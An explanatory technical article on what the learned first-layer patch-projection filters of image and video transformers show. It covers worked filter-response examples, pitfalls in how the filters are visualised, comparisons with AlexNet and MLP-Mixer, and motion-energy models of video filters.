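# What the first-layer filters of image and video transformers reveal about the features the models use

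## How a vision transformer turns pixels into its first features

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of vectors, one for each small piece, much as a language model processes a sentence. Transformers were first developed for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that an almost unmodified transformer could match the best image classifiers of the day if it was trained on enough images, and versions for video followed within months. The image and video versions share a standard first step, in which the model cuts its input into small blocks of pixels and multiplies each block by the same matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

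Each row of the first layer's weight matrix has exactly one weight per pixel value, so we can display it as a small picture. Some of these pictures look like edges or stripes, and others like a blob of blue against yellow. In a video model, each row becomes a short clip, sometimes with apparent movement. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and that affects its later computation. Whether the pictures can be read as a list of the model's features depends partly on what the first layer computes, which is simple enough to work out by hand.

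### Pixels, patches and tubes

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical input size, therefore holds 150,528 numbers. Software rescales them before the first layer. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022), a tutorial with code, uses two methods. For the original vision transformer, it rescales the values to between −1 and 1. For two later families, DeiT and DINO, it subtracts each colour's average over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and divides by its standard deviation. Zero then represents mid-grey under the first method and the average colour under the second, and darker values become negative.

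The model then cuts the image into patches, which are non-overlapping squares of P by P pixels. An image of height H and width W yields HW/P² patches. With P = 16, a 224 by 224 image gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196. With P = 32, it gives 49. Smaller patches take more computation because later layers compare every patch with every other. Halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of patches and multiplies the number of comparisons by sixteen.

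A 16 by 16 colour patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values. Flattening writes them all out in one column, always in the same order, but the first layer has no built-in information about which values were neighbours in the image. If the pixels of every patch were shuffled in the same way before training, the layer could learn just as well, with its weights shuffled to match. So when a trained filter shows a smooth stripe, the smoothness comes from training on real images, not from the layer's design.

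*ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to cut up a video clip. The first treats each frame as a separate image. The second cuts the clip into "tubelets", or tubes, which are blocks that span several frames as well as height and width. A tube of 2 by 16 by 16 pixels has 1,536 colour values and one of 4 by 16 by 16 has 3,072; *Rethinking Video ViTs* (2022) gives these as the usual sizes for the dense approach. A clip of 32 frames at 224 by 224 pixels yields 6,272 patches if the model takes every frame separately, or 3,136 tubes if each tube spans two frames.

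A tube filter can also compare one moment with the next. If the first layer receives one frame at a time, none of its filters can do this, and any representation of movement has to arise in later layers. The plain tube is still the usual design. For example, *JVT* (2026), a paper on generating video directly in pixels, uses it as the baseline for testing more elaborate first layers.

### The patch projection

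The first layer, called the patch projection or patch embedding, is one line of algebra:

z = Ex + b

Here x is the flattened patch, E is the learned matrix, b is a learned list of constants, and z is the resulting vector, called a token. If the token has D entries, E has D rows. Each row is a filter, and the k-th entry of the token is that filter's response:

z_k = E_k1 x_1 + E_k2 x_2 + … + E_k768 x_768 + b_k

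To compute a filter's response to a patch, the model multiplies each pixel value by the filter's weight at the same position, adds up the products, and adds a constant, b. It uses the same E for every patch of every image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write the product in the reverse order, which makes the filters columns, and leave out b. Purdue University's *Notebook 4*, a set of course notes, includes it. The constant shifts a filter's response by the same amount for every patch and does not appear in the filter's picture.

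ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original models, has tokens of 768 entries and therefore 768 filters. A 16 by 16 patch also happens to have 768 values, so E contains 589,824 weights, under one percent of the model's 86 million. ViT-Large has 1,024 filters, which is more than the number of values in a 16 by 16 patch but far fewer than the 3,072 in a 32 by 32 patch. With 32 by 32 patches, at least 2,048 independent patterns of pixel values could therefore be added to or subtracted from a patch without changing its token.

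Engineers usually program this layer as a convolution. A convolution slides a filter across an image and computes the same kind of weighted sum at each stop, and its stride is the distance between stops. With a P by P filter W_k and a stride of P, the output at row i and column j of the grid of stops is

z_k(i, j) = Σ W_k(u, v, c) · X(Pi + u, Pj + v, c) + b_k

where the sum runs over the three colours c and over u and v from 0 to P − 1. Since each step is exactly one filter wide, the stops coincide with the patches, and the sum contains the same 768 products as row k times the flattened patch. Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, describe the layer in just these terms, and *Multiview Transformers for Video Recognition* (2022) gives the video version, a three-dimensional convolution whose stride in time, height and width equals the size of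 the tube.

This convolution is unusual, though. Xiao and colleagues point out that convolutional networks had settled on small filters, 3 by 3 pixels, that move two pixels at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap. A vision transformer's patches don't overlap, so an edge that crosses the border between two patches is split in two. If the whole picture shifts by a few pixels, the same edge falls in a different place within its patch and produces different responses.

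### One response, worked by hand

Take a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels, dark (0) in its left half and bright (1) in its right half:

```
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
```

We apply three filters to it, with b set to zero. The vertical-edge filter has weights of −1 in its left half and +1 in its right half. The horizontal-edge filter has −1 in its top half and +1 in its bottom half. The uniform filter has +1 everywhere.

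For the vertical-edge filter, the eight dark pixels contribute nothing and the eight bright ones each meet a weight of +1, so the response is 8. For the horizontal-edge filter, four of the bright pixels lie in the top half and contribute −4, the other four contribute +4, and the response is 0. The uniform filter adds up the brightness and also gives 8. The token is (8, 0, 8). Other patches give other tokens:

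| Patch | Vertical-edge filter | Horizontal-edge filter | Uniform filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark left half, bright right half | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Bright left half, dark right half | −8 | 0 | 8 |
| Dark top half, bright bottom half | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Even grey (0.5 everywhere) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Only the rightmost column bright | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Dark left half, half-bright (0.5) right half | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The uniform filter gives the same response to the first four patches, so it carries no information about edges. The vertical-edge filter separates them well, and the sign of its response shows which side is bright. In the last two rows, one patch has a strong edge in the wrong place and the other has a weak edge in the right place, but each of the three filters responds equally to both, because three numbers can't capture all the information in sixteen pixels. A real model has hundreds of filters and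 can distinguish such patches, but only by combining many responses.

People have good reason to read a filter's picture as the pattern it detects. Leaving the constant aside, a response equals the length of the filter (the square root of its summed squares) times the length of the patch times the cosine of the angle between them. So among all patches of a given length, the one that looks like the filter produces the largest response. But many patches that look quite different also produce a response, as the table shows.

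### What follows the first layer

The model next adds to each token a vector that depends only on the patch's position in the image. It needs this vector because attention, the next operation, treats the tokens as an unordered set. In attention, each token takes in a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. A small two-layer neural network then processes each token separately. Attention and this network together make up a block, and ViT-Base stacks twelve blocks.

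The patch projection is linear, with no activation function after it. When Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a stack of convolutions, they omitted the usual normalisation and ReLU after the last convolution to stay consistent with the original design. The first nonlinearities come inside the first transformer block, in the layer normalisation that rescales each token, the attention weights, and the activation function of the MLP.

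Doubling the contrast of a patch around zero doubles every filter's response, except for the constant term. The −8 in the table passes to the next layer unchanged, so one filter can represent both an edge and its reverse. Determining whether an edge is present requires a threshold, which this layer lacks, so each filter only supplies a number that later layers might use to work that out.

### How a filter becomes a picture

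Gosthipaty and Paul publish the code for drawing the filters of a ViT-Base model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They extract the projection weights from the trained model, which gives 768 filters of 768 weights each. They rescale each filter separately so that its weights run from 0 to 1, the range a screen can display. Then they turn each filter back into a 16 by 16 image with three colour values per pixel, and show the first 128 in a grid.

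The rescaling can mislead viewers. It discards the size of the weights, so a filter with tiny, noisy weights looks as vivid as one with large weights. It also changes which shade represents zero. If a filter's weights run from −0.02 to 0.06, a weight of zero appears dark grey, a quarter of the way up the scale, and a viewer could easily mistake it for a negative weight. Rescaling doesn't work on a filter whose weights are all equal, because there is no range to stretch.

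An orange spot in a picture of a filter means that the red weight there is high and the blue weight low relative to the rest of that filter, not that the spot stands for an orange pixel. For a closely related kind of picture, Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, propose drawing the positive weights as one image and the negative weights, with their sign flipped, as another. They found that this brought out oppositions, such as orange against sky blue, that a single image can hide.

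A tube filter folds back into several small images, which are naturally printed as a strip of frames in time order from left to right. It makes sense to rescale the whole strip at once, since rescaling each frame separately would erase any difference in strength between them. Some strips are predictable before any training on video, because Arnab and colleagues start their video models from the filters of a trained image model. They either copy an image filter into every frame and divide by the number of frames, which gives a strip of one repeated picture, or place it in the central frame and fill the others with zeros, which leaves the rest of the strip blank. Neither strip contains any movement, so a moving pattern in the finished model must have come from the training on video.

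The other common method is to draw the principal components of the whole set of filters. It treats each filter as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, subtracts the average filter, and finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction is a list of weights, so it can be drawn as a picture in the same way as a filter. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used this method for the filter figure in their paper. The code in dctwan's blog post *Vision Transformer*, an unofficial reproduction, reduces the 1,024 filters of ViT-Large with 32 by 32 patches to 28 components and rescales each component separately.

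Each filter produces one entry of the token, but that entry may be arbitrary, since later layers can mix the entries in any way. A principal component summarises the set of filters and usually doesn't match any single one. Its sign is also arbitrary, so the same component can appear bright on dark in one figure and dark on bright in another. The components are ordered by how much the filters vary along each one, which may differ from how much later layers use it.

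### From receptive fields to AlexNet

Neuroscientists mapped patterns of this kind in living cells long before vision transformers existed. A visual neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual field where light changes the neuron's firing, and a map of it shows where light excites the cell and where light suppresses it. Stephen Kuffler found that the receptive fields of cells in the retina have a centre and a surrounding ring with opposite effects. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel tried Kuffler's spots of light on cells in the visual cortex of cats, but at first the cells did not respond. Then in 1958, according to *The life of the cortical column*, a cell they had been recording for hours began firing rapidly while they were sliding a black dot into their instrument. They went on to show, using bars of light at different angles, that a single cell responded most strongly to one orientation.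 *An adaptable neuromorphic model of orientation selectivity based on floating gate dynamics* discusses this result alongside Kuffler's.

According to *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*, Hubel and Wiesel defined "simple cells" as neurons that have separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, sum light roughly linearly across them, and balance excitation and inhibition under diffuse light. The vertical-edge filter in the worked example has all three properties. Later researchers reconstructed whole receptive fields from cells' responses to random patterns, assuming the cells were linear. A vision transformer's first layer is linear by design, and its filters can be read directly from the stored weights.

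Researchers often print a network's first layer partly because of AlexNet, the convolutional network whose success on ImageNet in 2012 set off the modern wave of deep learning. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 colour pixels and moving four pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches overlap. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a textbook chapter, describes the filters as edge and frequency detectors at various orientations, alongside colour-opponent blobs, which add some colour channels and subtract others. The network learned these patterns while being trained to name the object in a photograph. Alsallakh and colleagues, who redrew the set with each filter rescaled separately, compare the grey ones to Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade out from the centre and that researchers often use to model simple cells.

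AlexNet split its first layer between two graphics processors, and in every run the 48 filters on one came out mostly colourless and the 48 on the other mostly coloured. The patterns therefore depended partly on the network's architecture, not only on the training photographs. AlexNet also sets every negative response to zero straight after the first layer. If a filter responds to a reversed edge with −8, it passes on nothing, so the network needs a second filter of opposite sign to register that edge. A vision transformer's patch projection keeps negative responses, so one filter is enough for both edges.

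## What the filter pictures of image transformers show

Papers that show the filters of an image model's patch projection usually comment on them in a sentence or two. Some papers show every filter and others only the leading principal components, and the models differ in patch size and training. A reader comparing two figures can easily attribute a difference to training when it comes from what was plotted.

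### The original figure and its readers

Dosovitskiy and colleagues drew the leading principal components of the filters in ViT-L/32, the Large version of their model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which they had trained to classify labelled images. In their one sentence of comment, they liken the components to "plausible basis functions" for a "low-dimensional" summary of the detail inside a patch. Basis functions are patterns that can be added in different amounts to build other patterns. The researchers describe the set as a whole and don't claim that any one component detects an edge or a colour. "Low-dimensional" is accurate for ViT-L/32, whose tokens have fewer entries than its patches have pixel values, but not for ViT-L/16.

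*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, shows 28 of these components beside AlexNet's 96 filters. It finds oriented structure in both, but "more global support" in the transformer, meaning that the patterns spread over more of the available area. The survey links this to transformers' ability to relate distant parts of an image.

That reading is doubtful. The figure shows individual filters for AlexNet but principal components for the transformer, and principal components tend to look like waves filling the whole patch even when the filters they are computed from are small and local (the section on image statistics explains why). Also, a ViT-L/32 filter covers only one patch of 32 by 32 pixels, so the spread of its pattern within that patch doesn't show how far attention reaches across the image.

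Pye and Sinclair (2022), in *A Saccaded Visual Transformer for General Object Spotting*, saw "at least a passing resemblance" between the patterns and the receptive fields of higher animals. They also judged from what they call casual inspection that the patterns reconstruct edge detail poorly, and wondered whether vision transformers have trouble representing detailed shape. If they were judging by the 28 published components, a sharp edge would come out blurred whatever the remaining components contain, because sums of 28 patterns cover only 28 of the 3,072 dimensions of a patch. A model with 768 linearly independent filters and 16 by 16 patches loses no edge detail or other information at this step.

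### Complete sets of filters, and the effect of patch size

Trockman and Kolter (2022) asked in *Convolutions Attention MLPs Patches Are All You Need?* whether vision transformers owe their success partly to patches rather than attention. Their model, ConvMixer, cuts the image into patches and projects them as a vision transformer does, but every later layer is a convolution. They trained it on labelled ImageNet photographs and printed all the filters for two versions, one with 14 by 14 pixel patches and one with 7 by 7.

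They saw Gabor-like filters, "colorful globs", rough edge detectors, and some filters that "essentially look like noise". They suggested that the noisy filters might need longer training, more data or more regularisation (any measure that discourages a model from fitting chance details of its training images). They also warned that "we cannot read too much into the learned representations here".

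They also thought their filters were more structured than those of MLP-Mixer, an earlier model that passes information between patches through small neural networks instead of attention. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) shows the filters of two versions trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of about 300 million labelled images. The filters for 32 by 32 patches are Gabor-like and have low spatial frequency, while most of those for 16 by 16 patches have high frequencies and no clear structure. The paper reports the same difference at every model size.

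In ConvMixer, the filters for small patches looked to Trockman and Kolter like a shrunken copy of those for large patches, with no such contrast between them.

| Model | Patch side (pixels) | ImageNet accuracy | Look of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/32 | 32 | 75.5% | Gabor-like, low frequency |
| Mixer-B/16 | 16 | 80.0% | Mostly high frequency, no clear structure |
| ConvMixer | 14 | 76.9% or 78.9% | Gabor-like, colour blobs, some noise |
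| ConvMixer | 7 | 80.2% | Much the same, smaller |

(The caption and the text of the ConvMixer paper name different models for the 14-pixel figure, hence the two accuracies.)

In MLP-Mixer, the more accurate model has messier filters, so tidy filters don't indicate a better model. The pictures don't explain the accuracy either. When Trockman and Kolter changed only the patch size of ConvMixer-1536/20, from 7 to 14, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 78.9%. They found it unclear why models with such similar filters differed so much in accuracy. The number of tokens is an obvious candidate, because halving the patch side gives the later layers four times as many, and that could easily outweigh any effect of the first layer.

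"High frequency" here can refer to cycles per patch or cycles per pixel. A filter with two light-dark cycles across a 14-pixel patch has one cycle every 7 pixels. The same pattern in a 7-pixel patch has one cycle every 3.5 pixels, so it responds to detail twice as fine, but the two filters look identical when printed at the same size. ConvMixer's filters kept roughly the same number of cycles per patch at both patch sizes, so their frequency in the image roughly doubled. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patch size, because the two ConvMixers in the figures also differ in width, depth, activation function and length of training.

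In *FlexiViT*, Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) trained one vision transformer to work with ten patch sizes, from 8 to 48 pixels. The model stores a single set of 32 by 32 filters and resizes them to fit the patch size in use, so it can't show what a model would learn at each size separately. The paper shows the filters' first 80 principal components at the stored size and resized to 8 by 8 and 48 by 48, but includes no interpretation of them. The default model also started with filters from a trained model with 8 by 8 patches, enlarged to 32 by 32 by interpolation. Every filter was therefore smooth at the start of training, which may partly explain smoothness in the final figure.

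### Training with labels and without

The clearest evidence that training shapes the filters comes from *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025), which compares two training recipes, DeiT III and DINOv2. DeiT III trains a model to classify labelled photographs. DINOv2 uses no labels. Roughly, it trains the model to give matching outputs for different views of an image and to predict the outputs for hidden patches. Both sets of models learned from ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories.

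The filters from the two recipes looked different. DINOv2 seemed to produce more high-frequency patterns, and DeiT III clearer ones. Nordström and colleagues report a visible difference in standard vision transformers too, but the pictures they print come from their own variant of the architecture. In that variant, rotating a patch by a quarter turn or mirroring it changes its token in a fixed way, which restricts the filters to a few symmetry types. Filters of one type must look the same after every quarter turn and reflection, as the uniform filter in the worked example does. Others come in pairs that turn into each other, like the vertical-edge and horizontal-edge filters. The figure shows the first 16 principal components of each type.

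In DeiT III, the pattern for the fully symmetric type appeared round. Part of that roundness comes from the architecture, which rules out any pattern that changes when rotated by 90 degrees.

A model with high-frequency filters can still learn a great deal about its images. A standard ViT-Large with 16 by 16 patches reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet when trained with DeiT III. For a model of the same size trained with DINOv2, a linear classifier on the frozen outputs reached 80.9%.

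The labels may not explain the difference, because the recipes also differ in how they crop and distort the training images, in their regularisation and in their schedules. The caption doesn't give the model size, so the patch sizes may also differ. The Large models have 16 by 16 pixel patches under both recipes, but the Huge models have 14 by 14 patches under DeiT III and 16 by 16 under DINOv2. The comparison does show that training on the same photographs can produce different filters.

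This comparison is only a weak guide to newer models. DINOv3, Meta's 2025 successor to DINOv2, keeps the same training objective, as Nordström and colleagues note, so its filters might also lean towards fine patterns. But it learned from a far larger collection of images than ImageNet-1K, which could change how the filters look. The comparison is even less informative for encoders that learn from captioned images, such as Google's SigLIP 2 (2025), because their training objective matches neither recipe.

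### Edges and stripes

Oriented patterns are the most widely reported finding. They appear among ConvMixer's filters, in the 32-pixel version of MLP-Mixer and among the components of ViT-L/32, but the descriptions cover rather different patterns. A Gabor filter has several stripes and responds best to textures that match those stripes in width and angle. A "rough edge detector" has one light side and one dark side. A wave-like principal component may look like neither but still help to describe both.

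The architecture affects which edge filters should appear. ConvMixer applies an activation function immediately after its patch projection. In one of the two versions pictured, that function is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Like AlexNet, which also uses ReLU, this version needs separate filters for an edge and its reverse, while a vision transformer needs only one. The two kinds of model could therefore represent the same edges with different numbers of filters, so comparing the counts would overstate the difference between them.

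### Colour

Researchers say much less about colour. The plainest report of it is Trockman and Kolter's description of globs, which resemble the colour blobs in AlexNet's first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues don't mention colour in their comment, and the remarks on MLP-Mixer and DINOv2 are about frequency and clarity.

A coloured glob isn't necessarily a colour-opponent filter. A picture of one rescaled filter can look blue because the blue weights are positive and the others negative, or because all the weights are positive and the blue ones are largest. The weights themselves settle the matter. Let R, G and B be the sums of a filter's red, green and blue weights. An evenly coloured patch with pixel values r, g and b gives the response

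rR + gG + bB

leaving aside the constant. For grey, r, g and b are equal, so the response is proportional to R + G + B. If R = −1, G = −1 and B = 2, grey gives zero, blue (0, 0, 1) gives 2 and yellow (1, 1, 0) gives −2. That filter is colour-opponent. If the sums are 1, 1 and 2, it responds to brightness with a preference for blue, and a rescaled picture could still show a bluish glob.

This check takes a few lines of code and would replace a description of globs with a count. It works only for overall colour, because a filter with a blue left half and a yellow right half could have three sums of zero and still respond strongly to a coloured edge.

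### Filters that look like noise

A high-frequency filter can be perfectly regular, like a fine checkerboard, whereas a noise-like filter, such as one with independent random weights, mixes all frequencies with no regular arrangement. Trockman and Kolter describe a minority of ConvMixer filters as noise, and *MLP-Mixer* describes most of the 16-pixel filters as both high-frequency and unstructured. DINOv2 is said only to have more high-frequency patterns. Rescaling may also have made some filters with tiny, noisy weights look important.

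Trockman and Kolter suggest that the noise is a by-product of training. Weights start out random, and a weight that the images hardly influence may stay that way, or pick up new randomness from the order in which images arrive. Regularisation can also strongly affect learned patterns, as it did when heavy distortion of the training images changed the structure of units in the MLP-Mixer layers that pass information between patches.

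But too little training is a poor explanation for Mixer-B/16. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and the settings in *MLP-Mixer* allow a rough calculation of its effect. The learning rate peaks at 0.003 and the weight decay is 0.03. Assume that the optimiser multiplies the two, as is usual, that the learning rate falls steadily to zero, and that a batch holds 4,096 images, as in the original vision transformer. Seven passes over 300 million images then take about 510,000 steps, and decay alone would shrink a starting value by a factor of roughly

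exp(510,000 × 0.0015 × 0.03) ≈ exp(23)

or about ten billion. The random starting weights can't be showing through.

The comparison with Mixer-B/32 also suggests that the noise doesn't come mainly from a shortage of data. Both models saw the same images for the same number of passes, but Mixer-B/16 had four times as many patches per image to learn from and a quarter as many weights per filter. If a shortage of data were the main cause, the 16-pixel filters should have been cleaner than the 32-pixel ones, but they were not.

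Noise-like filters may instead carry useful fine detail, such as texture or the exact position of an edge. A filter needn't look orderly to be useful. In another experiment in *MLP-Mixer*, the researchers shuffled the pixels within every patch in the same way, along with the order of the patches, and trained a new Mixer-B/16. Its accuracy curve matched the normal model's exactly. Any smooth filter in the normal model would look like static if its pixels were shuffled this way, but it would give the same output on the shuffled patches.

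The two readings predict different results:

| Test | Noise is a by-product | Noise-like filters carry fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| Train longer, or with more data or regularisation | The noise fades | The fine patterns remain |
| Repeat training from new random weights | The noise is unrelated between runs | Together, the filters cover the same fine patterns in each run |
| Blur the noise-like filters in a finished model | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls, most of all on tasks that need detail |
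| Train on blurred images | The noise remains | The fine patterns lose their purpose and fade |

An experiment by Beyer and colleagues comes close to the blurring test. They took a trained ViT-Base with 8 by 8 patches and shrank both its filters and its input images to half size, which kept the number of patches the same but left each with only 4 by 4 pixels. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 44.5% with the best of four resizing methods. Fine detail therefore accounted for about eight percentage points of that model's accuracy, at least without retraining. However, the test removed fine detail from every filter, so it doesn't show whether the untidy filters had been supplying it.

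Both readings may be right about different filters. A third possibility, discussed in a later section, is that single filters look disorderly because each one mixes several orderly patterns that later layers separate. The individual filters would then look like noise, while their principal components would look clean. This may partly explain the contrast between MLP-Mixer's published figure, which shows single filters, and the original vision transformer's, which shows principal components.

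### Chosen examples and missing measurements

In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) make the strongest claims about single filters. They studied a trained vision transformer with 768 filters of 16 by 16 pixels. For a given filter, they multiplied each pixel of every patch by the weight at the same position and displayed the products as an image. They concluded that filter 714 activates well on elephants and fishes, and filter 732 on dogs and cats. In their view, the large filters of a vision transformer can pick out types of object at a stage where the small filters of convolutional networks detect only edges and lines.

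The method can't show that filter 714 detects elephants. The model adds up the 768 products and passes on one number per patch. Nguyen and colleagues display the products before the addition, so the result is the original photograph, including any elephant in it, seen through a repeating tinted pattern. They also chose only two filters and a few photographs, and didn't measure how filter 714 responds to elephants across many images, or to grey rocks. A fair test would record the filter's summed output across thousands of labelled images and check how well it separates elephants from everything else.

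Selective display is a milder problem elsewhere. Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed only the leading components, and Gosthipaty and Paul only the first 128 filters. The ConvMixer sets include every filter, but readers must still judge which ones count as Gabor filters. "Clearer", "more structured" and "no clear structure" have no agreed scale, so the same words may mean different things in different papers.

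One could score a filter by how much of it the best-fitting Gabor pattern accounts for, or by the share of its power at high spatial frequencies. If "high" means that either the horizontal or the vertical frequency is above half the maximum, independent random weights have about three quarters of their power there, because they spread it evenly across frequencies. A filter with a much lower share is smoother than noise, and one with a much higher share is tuned to fine detail. Another score, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions a set of filters uses, and is discussed later for the first layer of a 2026 encoder.

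Even a good score for appearance would not measure how much a filter matters to the model. Beyer and colleagues enlarged the same 8 by 8 filters to 16 by 16 in two ways, and enlarged the images to match. The model's accuracy was 12.8% with ordinary interpolation and 52.3%, almost exactly the original figure, with a method designed to preserve each filter's responses. They suspect that part of the loss comes from the magnitude of the tokens, because after ordinary interpolation each response sums four times as many products and comes out roughly four times too large. Pictures of the filters don't show this change if each filter is rescaled for display.

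## What the filter pictures of video models show about movement

A tube filter is a clip of weights a few frames long. Over those frames, its pattern may fade, reverse its contrast or change colour in place, or it may slide across the patch. A sliding pattern can distinguish rightward from leftward movement, which a pattern that only flickers in place can't do alone. Researchers use phrases such as "temporal structure" for both kinds.

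### Movement as a slanted stripe

Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, describe a simple way to picture movement. When a vertical bar slides to the right, every row of the image is the same, so we can look at just one. If we plot position along that row from left to right and time from top to bottom, the bar traces a slanted strip. The strip is vertical for a still bar, closer to horizontal for a faster bar, and slanted the other way for a bar moving left.

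Detecting movement is then much like detecting the orientation of an edge, which a linear filter can help with. A movement filter appears in this plot as slanted stripes. When the filter is printed as a strip of frames, the stripes shift sideways by the same amount from each frame to the next.

Adelson and Bergen show that a slanted filter responds to a bar that jumps in small steps much as it does to one that moves smoothly, so it matters little that a video contains only separate frames if they are close enough together. Large jumps are ambiguous in direction. Stripes that repeat every four pixels look the same whether they jump three pixels to the right or one to the left, so no filter can tell which way they moved.

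### One filter, worked by hand

Take a single row of four pixels over four frames. Number the pixels x = 0 to 3 and the frames t = 0 to 3, and give the filter the weights

w(x, t) = cos(π(x − t)/2)

which come out as

```
           x=0   x=1   x=2   x=3
frame 0     1     0    −1     0
frame 1     0     1     0    −1
frame 2    −1     0     1     0
frame 3     0    −1     0     1
```

The 1 that starts at the left moves one pixel to the right in each frame, so its positions form a diagonal down the table. We compute responses as before, with b set to zero.

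If the input clip matches the filter exactly, eight of the products are 1 and the rest are 0, so the response is 8. The leftward clip, cos(π(x + t)/2), has the same first frame, but its stripes move the other way. Its four frames contribute 2, −2, 2 and −2, so the response is 0. A single linear filter can therefore be selective for direction.

But the response also depends on where the stripes are. If the rightward pattern starts a quarter of a cycle later, one pixel further along here, the filter gives 0. If it starts half a cycle later, every bright pixel becomes dark and the filter gives −8. For a delay of φ, with a full cycle equal to 2π, the response is 8 cos φ. A response of 0 could therefore come from leftward movement, a blank clip, or rightward movement in the wrong position.

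Whatever its weights, a linear filter that responds to a striped pattern will respond differently depending on the pattern's position. Shifting the pattern by half a cycle reverses its sign, which reverses the sign of the filter's response. If the response is 8 at one position, it is −8 after a half-cycle shift, and it passes through 0 in between.

### Motion energy

The remedy is a second filter with the same stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, sin(π(x − t)/2). Its response is 8 sin φ, which is strongest where the first filter gives zero. Squaring both responses and adding them gives 64 cos² φ + 64 sin² φ, which is 64 for every φ.

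| Input clip | Cosine filter | Sine filter | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward, matching start | 8 | 0 | 64 |
| Rightward, an eighth of a cycle later | 5.7 | 5.7 | 64 |
| Rightward, a quarter of a cycle later | 0 | 8 | 64 |
| Rightward, half a cycle later | −8 | 0 | 64 |
| Leftward, any start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same stripes standing still, any start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adelson and Bergen call this sum motion energy and proposed it as a model of how people perceive movement. A further stage in their model compares the energies for opposite directions. A comparison like this is necessary because energy also depends on contrast. Doubling the contrast of the rightward clip raises its energy from 64 to 256 without changing its speed.

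The linear patch projection can contain both filters but can't square their responses, so a steady signal for movement can't appear before the first transformer block. There, an attention score multiplies one weighted sum of token entries by another, so it can contain squares of filter responses. The activation function in the small network after attention can also approximate these squares. A later section covers the depth at which direction becomes readable in trained models.

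### A moving filter as the sum of two flickering ones

The moving filter has a simpler make-up than its picture suggests. By a standard rule of trigonometry,

cos(π(x − t)/2) = cos(πx/2) cos(πt/2) + sin(πx/2) sin(πt/2)

Each product on the right is a space-time separable filter, meaning one fixed spatial pattern multiplied by one time course. Written out, they are

```
             first product       second product
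frame 0      1   0  −1   0       0   0   0   0
frame 1      0   0   0   0       0   1   0  −1
frame 2     −1   0   1   0       0   0   0   0
frame 3      0   0   0   0       0  −1   0   1
```

Neither picture contains any movement. The first pattern appears, vanishes, returns with its contrast reversed and vanishes again. The second does the same one frame later and one pixel to the side. The first filter responds with 4 to both the matching rightward clip and the leftward one. The second responds with 4 to the rightward clip and −4 to the leftward one, but the sign doesn't indicate direction, because delaying either clip by half a cycle flips the sign of the response. Adding the two filters' responses gives 8 for rightward and 0 for leftward, and subtracting the second from the first gives 0 for rightward and 8 for leftward.

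Adelson and Bergen built their moving filters out of separable ones because a nerve cell with a slanted receptive field would need a different, carefully matched time course at every position, which would be difficult to construct. A patch projection can learn slanted filters directly, since it learns a separate weight for every pixel in every frame. But it doesn't have to, because the next layer can add and subtract the responses of flickering filters.

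So a model can have information about direction even if its filter figure shows no moving patterns. For the same reason, it is reasonable to split the layer into a spatial part and a temporal part, as in the factorised patch projection of *JVT* (see the section on experiments).

### Filters with only two frames

Many tubes are much shorter than the one in the example. VideoMAE, a video transformer that learns by rebuilding hidden parts of clips, uses tubes that cover 2 frames and 16 by 16 pixels, according to *SphereVideo* (2026). Each VideoMAE filter is therefore a pair of small images.

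A two-frame filter can separate leftward from rightward movement and still be poor at separating slow from fast. If we keep only frames 0 and 1 of the cosine and sine filters, the sum of squares is 16 for rightward stripes and 0 for leftward ones, wherever the stripes start. For stationary stripes it is 8, half its value for movement at the preferred speed, whereas the four-frame version gave 0. A two-frame filter is also difficult to judge by eye, because the only visible sign of movement is that the second image is a slightly shifted copy of the first.

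These filters matter because little else in such a model is designed for video. *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (2022) describes a similar model in which only the patch and position embeddings build in anything about space and time. If the patch projection doesn't compare neighbouring frames, the general-purpose attention layers have to learn to do so.

### What convolutional video networks learned

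Researchers inspected the filters of convolutional video networks for years before video transformers arrived. These filters are small three-dimensional blocks of weights, which we can draw in the same way.

The clearest moving filters come from a network trained to estimate movement. In *Learning to Extract Motion from Videos in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Teney and Hebert (2016) trained a network to predict optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each pixel moves between frames. Its first layer takes three grey frames, and its filters typically respond to patterns that travel across the image. The network then squares the filters' responses, much as the motion energy model does. It takes the largest squared response within a small neighbourhood, which has roughly the same effect as the motion energy model's pairing of each filter with one shifted by a quarter cycle.

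Training can therefore find slanted filters, and eight video sequences were enough. But Teney and Hebert had derived the network from the motion energy model, removed differences in brightness and contrast from the input, and forced the filters for different directions to be rotated copies of one another. Most video models are trained for higher-level tasks, and Teney and Hebert remark that networks trained on video for such tasks had shown little ability to develop their own representations of movement.

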